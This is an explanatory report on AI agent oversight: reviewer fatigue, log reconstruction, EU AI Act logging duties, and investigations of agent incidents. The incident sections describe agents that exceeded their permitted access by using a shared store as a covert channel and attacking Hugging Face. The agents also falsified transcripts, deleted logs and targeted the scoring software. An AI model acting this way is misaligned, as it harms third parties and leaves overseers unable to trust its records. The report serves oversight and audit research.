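Reid and colleagues warn that frequent requests also cause decision fatigue, in which a reviewer examines each request less carefully until approval becomes a reflex. They describe automation bias, where reviewers trust automated outputs too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Over time, people may lose the skills they need to judge the work. They base these warnings on research into human oversight in general and do not measure how quickly these effects appear with agents.

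More direct evidence is limited. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the reports that agents write about their own work, summarises several studies. In one, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. In another, 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. A third compared ways of overseeing agents that use computers and found that the choice of method affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. These results fit the warning about fatigue, but none isolates the effect of repeated approval requests.

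A simple example makes the warning plausible. Suppose one in 500 payments is wrong and a reviewer checks 250 a day. At one minute each, the checks take over four hours, and the reviewer sees a wrong payment about once every two days. If the company also requires approval of the query and of the Checker's decision, the reviewer has 750 requests a day, which would take twelve and a half hours at the same pace. The reviewer would have to work much faster, and almost all the requests should still be approved.

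Reid and colleagues therefore propose a maximum number of requests per reviewer. When the queue exceeds this limit, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Fixed rules can decide on low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. The company should also track how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule an agent.

They also suggest adding known errors to the queue. The company could insert 20 test payments addressed to old accounts, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the bank. If the reviewer stops 12, the detection rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 50–70%. The reviewer should then judge similar payments without time pressure. If the detection rate rises to 95%, the workload is probably the cause. If it stays at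 60%, the requests probably lack the information the reviewer needs, and hiring more reviewers would not fix that.

### Why readable logs can still be hard to review

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may struggle to oversee a group of agents. Reid and colleagues argue that the difficulty remains when every agent's log is complete and readable, because the reviewer still has to combine the logs into one account of what the system did.

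In the invoice run, each agent's log makes sense on its own, and neither records that the date was lost. The reviewer can find the fault only by remembering the date from the Searcher's log and noticing that it is missing from the Checker's.

Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight developers before building DiLLS. All of them found it mentally demanding to get an overview of a run, and some took notes and reorganised the log by hand. One pointed out that a failed action may not matter if a later action makes up for it, so judging an action on its own can mislead. The work of reviewing a run also grows quickly with the number of agents, because four agents form six pairs that could exchange information and ten agents form 45.

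Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers a diagram of how information flows between agents, and recording each handoff in human-readable form with the sender, receiver, task and relevant context. Overseers would more easily notice that the date of the supplier record was missing if the handoff had an empty field for it.

### Reconstructing a finished run

Reid and colleagues propose a test of whether reviewers can follow what a group of agents did. The company regularly picks finished runs and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why it happened, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. It then measures the reconstruction's accuracy, the time it took, the handoffs the reviewer missed, and the reviewer's confidence.

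For the invoice run, a full answer would include these points:

- The Searcher returned the account ending in 4417, the Checker approved it and the Payer sent \$1,840 to it.
- The Checker approved the account without having received its date. The stated reason was that it matched the search result.
- The database gave the year 2021, and the Searcher left it out of its result.
- Someone could have stopped the payment at any point between the database's answer and the transfer.

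The three handoffs are the task for the Searcher, the account number for the Checker and the approval for the Payer. Two reviewers might get these invented scores:

| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct points out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Time | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Missed handoffs out of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence out of 5 | 3 | 5 |

Reviewer B looks more efficient and is more confident, but missed the handoff where the date disappeared. A company that measured only speed and confidence would choose the wrong reviewer, or the wrong display if the two had used different ones.

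The test needs an answer key. Writing one takes time and experts may disagree about the answers, as with the labels in Who&When and TraceElephant, so the key should accept more than one answer where the evidence supports it. For questions about the Checker's reasons, the key can only require what the log supports, since the Checker's stated reason may not be the true one. The company should also include successful runs, or reviewers will know in advance that there is a fault to find, as the developers in the DiLLS experiment did.

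A reviewer who scores well can explain a run afterwards, which helps with accountability. To test control, the company could stop the log just before the transfer and ask the reviewer whether to release the payment, giving them no more time than the job normally allows.

### What a summary leaves out

Reviewers could use tools instead of reading the logs in full. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group, summarise and visualise logs. The experiments partly support this, since people reported more failures with DiLLS and found errors faster with the last Magentic-UI interface. In the invoice run, a search for "error" would find nothing, but a reviewer who already had a suspicion could search for "4417" and find the database's answer with the year 2021 in it.

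But a summary can hide the fault. DiLLS labels each action as completed, failed or not started, and every action in the invoice run would presumably count as completed. A reviewer who used these labels to decide where to look would not open the record containing the date. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that generates the summaries can make mistakes, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an overview of the process can hide errors in individual steps.

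One DiLLS participant avoided this problem. According to the summary, the agents were making progress, but she noticed that they had only found the same web address as under their previous plan. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had judged their progress without considering everything they had learned earlier. The link from the summary to the log helped her because she already doubted the summary.

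A summary can reduce the problem by listing what the agents assumed and what they failed to find. Participants in the Magentic-UI experiments praised the lists of assumptions, and one preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. For the invoice, the most important item to list would be the assumption that an account last updated in 2021 is still current.

However, an assumption can appear in a list only if somebody notices it. In the comparison of the three summaries, the researchers prepared the annotations by hand, and software might miss more than they did. The annotations also followed the log even where it was wrong, so a requirement marked as met in the log was marked as met in the checklist. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for software that finds important choices an agent made without telling the user, such as assumptions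 and departures from instructions, and points to the evidence in the record.

A company could use the reconstruction test to measure how its own summaries affect reviewers. It would give half the reviewers the original logs and the other half summaries with links to the logs, and include some runs in which the summary omits the decisive detail. If the second group is faster overall but misses most of those omissions, the summaries are suitable for choosing which runs to examine but not as the only basis for approving a payment.

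## Investigations of real incidents from logs

At the end of July 2026, three outside investigators began reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had no answer key, whereas a company that tests its reviewers on finished invoice runs can write one in advance.

### What happened at Hugging Face

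OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to obtain a secret piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, with no approved way to contact one another. But the agents drew software packages from one shared store, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

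METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's report, the agents obtained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

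### Six days on site

OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. They read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly through software. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also had a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

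The investigators at first had only about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and then about 285. To find out how much was missing, they picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and put the share of messages with an identifiable author at roughly 30%. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more.

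Other auditors could use this check whenever they have two records of the same events. For the invoice system, they could pick 100 transfers from the bank's statements and see whether each one appears in the agents' log.

The extra data showed that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, on a small scale in every case the investigators found. They learned this only on the third visit, so a report based on the planned two days would have missed it.

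The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover them all in the time available, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, which would have been unnecessary if every record had included a time. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the rest. If an agent saw 10:00 at its 100th entry and 11:00 at its 200th, they dated the 150th to 10:30. Such an estimate can be wrong if one action took 50 minutes and the others took seconds. They checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases.

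### An AI model as analyst

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 15,000 words an hour would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about \$400,000 worth of access that OpenAI provided free.

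These agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. They call the analysis agents "often-unreliable". For example, one left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

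Bias may be harder to find than errors like these. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

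Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out and was not confident that it would have noticed. Giving the same passages to another developer's model would have been a useful check. That model might share some of Sol's weaknesses, but it would have had less obvious reason to excuse Sol's conduct. Still, the investigators are probably right that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. It makes sense to trust their findings in proportion to how much a person could check. Verifying who wrote a message is easier than verifying a summary of hundreds of agents' motives.

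### Sequence and coordination

The investigators could follow the attack from agent to agent because they had both the messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. On 9 July, the agent that opened the main board asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. The next morning, a second agent found and posted credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Other agents reproduced the method, and hundreds joined in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on the servers and began to coordinate the attack.

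An investigator had to infer from the invoice log what the Payer relied on. Here, the agent that read the message often mentioned it in its chain of thought, along with what it meant to do about it. That is much better evidence of a connection between two agents, though the chain of thought may still not faithfully describe what drove the decision.

The records also showed how the agents divided the work. They named owners for tasks, announced plans and let others veto them. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, mostly for projects to deceive the test's scoring software. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, so an overseer who looked only for the busiest agent would have blamed the wrong one for the attack.

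Naming a single responsible agent makes little sense in this case. A different group of agents had started another message board about five hours before the main one, so stopping the agent that opened the main board might only have delayed the others. Decisions by OpenAI's staff also mattered, such as restarting the tests on 7 July. The transcripts can show who posted the credentials, but other records, such as emails and approval forms, are needed to divide responsibility among the agents' developer, the people who ran the test and the people who monitored it. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

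### Why the agents attacked

The analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled the reasons in their chains of thought. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
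| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scoring software in about 60 cases and solutions or earlier attempts in about 30. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels closely, and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that understanding the scoring software was the more important aim. OpenAI could try to prevent this behavior by keeping solutions out of the agents' reach, but if METR is right, that would leave the agents' main motive intact. METR's evidence is more detailed, but it consists largely of labels that nobody had time to check.

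The agents had already worked out how to produce a correct flag. They were still interested in the scoring software, partly because they mistakenly believed it would check their transcripts and reject the flag if they had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not enabled any such check. The transcripts are good evidence of this belief, since many agents discussed it at length and did laborious work because of it.

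Both reports also connect the behaviour with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents' reasoning fits this association. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

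The investigators needed to rerun agents on solvable tasks to test the cause directly. They could not, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and locked it away after the incident. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it ruled out the most informative counterfactual experiments. OpenAI later built its own test and found, in experiments it calls preliminary, that a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products.

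The investigators do not know why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They also did not establish how agents used the administrator rights they gained over the package store on 13 July. A search of the logs found between three and six agents that had considered alerting people and none that had done so. Such searches can miss cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

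### Where to keep the records

Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism recorded them. If OpenAI had kept only the files inside the environments, the agents could have removed much of the evidence.

The falsified entries in the transcripts show that the software that observes an action and writes the record has to be out of the agent's reach, even if the file is stored elsewhere. For the invoice system, the company could compare the Payer's reports with the bank's record of transfers, which the Payer cannot alter.

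Agents might also have altered the message board before it was copied. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting a message and thought important changes were unlikely, but they had no transcripts from that later intrusion. A company should copy records and the latest value of any hash chain to a separate system as they arrive, before anyone suspects an incident.

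Copying records promptly also protects them from ordinary technical failures. When an environment reset, it erased recent parts of the agent's transcript. The investigators estimate that they lost 3–4% of the agents' activity this way. Some agents also communicated outside the main board, so even a perfect copy of the board would have missed some of their messages.

OpenAI states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts. Both accounts could be correct if graders and monitors used a separate record, but OpenAI does not say that they did. An outside auditor would need to compare the two records to settle the question.

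### The terms of access

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigation left out the first message boards in May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings.

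There are serious reasons not to treat the investigation as a full account. The company under investigation chose the dates and the questions, assembled the data and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had over 100. The investigators took no payment apart from free model access. They write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

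METR and Redwood say, however, that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it, and they stand by their findings. OpenAI also provided more data when they showed that the first sets were incomplete. Their report includes embarrassing details, which suggests that the conditions did not prevent criticism of the agents' behaviour. The restrictions on what they could examine are a larger problem. OpenAI's report covers much of the excluded period, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but confirming OpenAI's account was outside METR and Redwood's remit.

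The two reports differ even on a simple count. METR says the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials found two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. The numbers may come from different searches or definitions. A shared evidence file that linked each finding to a specific log entry would let readers check whether they do.

### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them. The dates in OpenAI's report show where the delays occurred.

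| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent use a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of the package store | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
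| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | It informed Hugging Face |

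The alert on 19 July came 11 days after the agents' first messages on the rebuilt store and 22 days after the alert on 27 June. The responders to the June alert already had evidence that agents were using the store as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realize this. More logging would not have solved that problem, because someone had already read the relevant records. That person needed a rule for when to stop the test.

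OpenAI linked the agents' activity to the attack on Hugging Face only by comparing evidence with that company. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents left on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store. Neither company's logs had been enough to identify both the source and the target of the attack. When agents act on other organisations' systems, investigators need a way to match the organisations' records quickly.

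OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough here, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to control over several groups of machines, but it would be far too slow for the invoice payment.

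### Detection and reporting in two other cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July it noticed "unusual data transfers" from its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour. AISI then declared an incident, ended the tests and started to quarantine its systems, according to Out-Law.

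AISI found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. As far as AISI knows, the attempts failed and caused no real harm.

The one-hour response is impressive, but it counts only the time after AISI noticed the transfers. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so some of it had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The comparable delay at OpenAI was 11 days, in a much larger set of tests. Unusual traffic may have been easier to notice among AISI's fewer runs, so the shorter delay does not by itself show that AISI had better monitoring.

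People outside the organisation may have to wait much longer to learn of an incident. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the company reportedly told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. These dates do not show when OpenAI itself noticed. If it noticed in September, it mainly needed better detection. If it already had the evidence in June or July, the delay was in reporting, and better monitoring would not have shortened it. An incident report should therefore give separate dates for the first unauthorised action, the first alert, the decision to stop the agents and the first notice to those affected.

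### Incidents that nobody noticed

These cases became public because a monitor raised an alert, a victim noticed an attack or an organisation disclosed what its agents had done, so they cannot show how often logs are good enough to explain an incident. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, and an organisation notices 10 and can explain 9 of those from its logs. The success rate in its published reports would be 90%, but nobody would have tried to explain the other 90 incidents. The logs for those may well be worse, because poor logs make an incident harder to notice.

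Searching old records can find some of the missing cases. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of earlier runs and found that some agents had already learned during training to use improvised channels to contact each other. But OpenAI was looking for behaviour it had just learned to recognise, so the same records could still contain a different kind of failure.

The overlap between two independent monitors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. If one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, then the second caught half of the first one's cases. If it also caught half of all incidents, the total is about 30. Together the monitors found 25, so both missed about five. In practice, both will tend to miss the same subtle incidents, which makes the estimate too low.

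A company could get better evidence by planting errors in a test copy of its system. It could then give investigators the logs from every planted error, including errors the monitors missed, and measure how often they find the cause.

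## Legal duties to keep records and surveys of practice

METR and Redwood could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make such records compulsory for some AI systems. It places most of the duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds the invoice system for its own use is both.

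### Whether the invoice system is high-risk

The duties to keep logs apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in an area listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device.

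Paying a supplier's invoice is not on the Annex III list, and the invoice system is not a safety component of a product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems that serve only purposes such as automation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Act's logging rules therefore almost certainly don't cover the invoice run. Tax and accounting law may require the company to keep the invoice and the bank's confirmation, but neither record would show that the Searcher left out a date.

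Suppose the company uses the same design to decide whether private customers may pay in instalments. The Searcher retrieves a customer's credit record, the Checker recommends a decision, and a fourth agent sends it. The Searcher reports an unpaid debt but omits that the record dates from 2021. The customer has since paid the debt, but the company refuses the request. This fault has the same structure as the one in the invoice run, but this system is on the list because it assesses a person's creditworthiness. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, and must then document that assessment. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as credit assessment systems normally do.

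### What to record and how long to keep it

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, or helping the deployer monitor its operation.

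Article 12 gives a detailed list of minimum log contents only for systems that identify people from a distance by their physical features. These must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The credit system is not one of these, so its provider could log the database query and the final decision, leave out the Checker's input, and argue that this was appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could answer that nobody can identify the risk of deciding on old debts without seeing what the Checker received. The regulator would have the better argument, but Article 12 doesn't settle the question. It also doesn't mention protecting log entries against later changes.

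*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply when people and AI share the work. These logs record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is one reading of the law, which regulators need not adopt. It fits the credit example, where every tool call succeeded and the fault was in a handoff.

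Article 19, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for deployers and covers only logs "under their control". Both retention periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change them. Banks and similar institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

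Six months may be too short for the credit customer. If the company refuses the request in January and the customer learns of the outdated record in September, the company may already have deleted the log. A regulator could say that credit decisions need a longer period, but Articles 19 and 26 give no figure other than the six-month minimum.

### Oversight by people

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

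The reviewer in the credit system therefore needs the date of the debt, enough time to check it and the authority to overrule the Checker, not just a button that confirms a refusal. Article 14 sets no minimum standard for this oversight, such as the share of wrong answers that reviewers must catch. A provider could plant errors in its own system, measure the share that reviewers catch and publish the result.

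Deployers have their own duty to provide competent oversight and monitor the system's operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, would instead expect a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. The trigger is particularly important because people can see a warning and not intervene. OpenAI's staff read an alert about ExploitGym two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

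### Explanations for the people affected

*Article 86* lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer when three conditions hold:

- The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

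The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, this right to an explanation does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure. It is also limited where EU or national law restricts it, or where EU law already provides such a right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions.

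The credit customer could use Article 86, but the supplier waiting for the lost payment could not, because the invoice system is not in Annex III. A useful explanation to the customer would be that one agent found a debt in a record from 2021, a second recommended refusal because of it, and an employee confirmed the refusal. The customer could then prove that the debt no longer exists. An explanation that the assessment "considered several financial factors" would be hard to contest.

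Article 86 does not give the customer a right to see the log or a model's chain of thought, or require the deployer to check its explanation against the log. A company could ask a language model to explain the refusal clearly and send the customer a reason that played no part in the decision. Linking each sentence of the explanation to a log entry would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### When the rules apply

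The July amendment postponed most of these duties but left their content alone.

| Rules | Systems | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Annex III, such as the credit system | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Annex I, such as AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |

The postponement covers three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as August 2026. A customer could therefore argue that the right to an explanation already exists, while a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Even if the customer wins, Article 12 would not have required the company to log the information needed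 for a good explanation.

If the company puts the credit system into service before 2 December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model or rewrite its instructions. The amendment does not specify whether either counts as a significant change, which could determine whether the company has to log anything.

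### When each company holds part of the log

The Act assigns duties for "an AI system" with a provider and a deployer. That works reasonably well if one company runs all four agents in the invoice system. Suppose instead that it runs the Planner and Payer but buys the Searcher and Checker from two vendors.

| Who holds the records | What they show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It requested an account, received an approval and paid | How old the supplier record was |
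| The Searcher's vendor | The database returned the year 2021, and the Searcher omitted it | Whether anyone relied on the result |
| The Checker's vendor | The Checker received an account without a date and approved it | Whether a date was available |

The Searcher's vendor can show where the date disappeared, but only someone with all three sets of logs can trace the mistake from there to the payment. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the company discovers the loss after 45, the record of where the date disappeared is gone. OpenAI and Hugging Face had a similar problem, because neither company could identify both ends of the attack from its own logs alone.

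Even in the high-risk version, the duty to keep logs might not help, because it covers only logs under the company's control, which excludes the vendors' logs. A vendor that supplies only a component may not be the provider of the whole system. The amended Article 25 fills part of this gap by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of a model, tool or service specifies the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. The European Union has also made breaches of this rule subject to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

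A written agreement has to exist before the agents start work, which is a problem if the Planner can choose another company's agent during a run. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that current liability rules mostly assume one agent and an identifiable developer. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the law does not specify how to divide responsibility if agents from three companies cause a loss together.

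Older legal doctrines are also hard to apply. Product liability rules for manufacturers that assemble parts assume that somebody chose the parts. If the Planner picks the Checker by itself, a court has to decide whether the Planner's developer assembled the product. Rules that make an employer liable for its agents' actions depend on who authorised the action, and no person chose this combination. A court could also treat all three companies as jointly at fault, but it would need to know what each contributed in order to divide the loss.

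Srinivasan proposes mandatory logging of each agent's identity, developer, instructions and output at every handoff. She also wants verifiable identities for agents and a rule on who pays for losses. One such rule would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is responsible unless it can prove otherwise. In the invoice case, the Planner's developer would bear the loss first, although the Planner may have made no mistake. The developer would then have a strong reason to use only agents whose vendors keep and share their logs. The presumption would be hard on small developers whose customers choose the other agents.

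She gives no measurements to support her claim that interactions between agents typically go unlogged. She also regards OpenTelemetry's conventions as essentially the tracing that liability analysis would require, but by default they leave out the messages in which the invoice's date went missing. Until the law is clearer, the company can specify in its contracts which fields each vendor records, under which trace identifier, how long the vendor keeps them, and how quickly it hands them over after a loss.

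### Standards for logs and for agents' identities

A technical standard could replace the vague parts of Article 12 with a list of fields. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international standard as a final draft, but the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, already numbers it as a 2026 edition.

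The international document supplies the technical foundation, and the European standards connect such work to the Act. A company that follows an approved European standard can presume that it complies with the articles the standard covers. The EU gave the delay in these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A company that builds its logging software now therefore has to guess at some details or make its records easy to extend.

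The United States has started with agents' identities and connections. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity by 2 April.

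These consultations create no duty to keep a log, but Pillsbury expects that the resulting standards could influence procurement and financial supervision. An identity standard would help with the invoice if it connected the Checker to the vendor responsible for it, but it would not show which account the Checker saw.

### What surveys show about practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the origins, design, capabilities and safety features of 30 prominent agents, using published material and correspondence with developers. It found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. The index measures what developers disclose, and a developer may keep excellent logs without publishing anything about them. Its sample of well-known products also shows little about the systems that companies build for themselves.

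*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies on how organisations build and evaluate agents. In 68% of cases, the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people for evaluation. Someone could read a run of that length, so the invoice run is a fair example. However, people who answer such surveys may be more careful than other developers, and the figures do not show what anyone keeps after the evaluation.

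Agents' work has also become riskier. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. This increase explains why monitoring matters more now, but it does not measure monitoring itself.

The article also cites a figure from business, that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. It does not describe the sample or give the wording of the question, and the respondents handle security alerts, not agents' logs. The figure is at most a warning about what could happen to people who review agents' alerts all day. None of these figures shows how many companies could produce a complete trace of a run from three months ago, which is what would be most useful for an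 overseer to know. A survey could test this by choosing a run at random and asking for its trace, instead of asking managers whether they keep logs.

### The cost of keeping and reading logs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractically expensive for a bank to keep and process logs of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and interaction between agents. The costs of retention and processing can be very different. The table assumes 10,000 runs a day, four bytes of text per token, storage at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, and a model that reads a million tokens for \$1.

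| | Invoice runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Text after six months | 37 GB | 7,320 GB |
| Storage per month, once six months have accumulated | \$0.73 | \$146 |
| One reading of a day's runs by a model | \$50 | \$10,000 |

The prices are illustrative. Commercial monitoring services may charge far more than plain storage, and a log that repeats the full input at every step grows much faster. Even so, storing the text probably costs much less than having a model read it.

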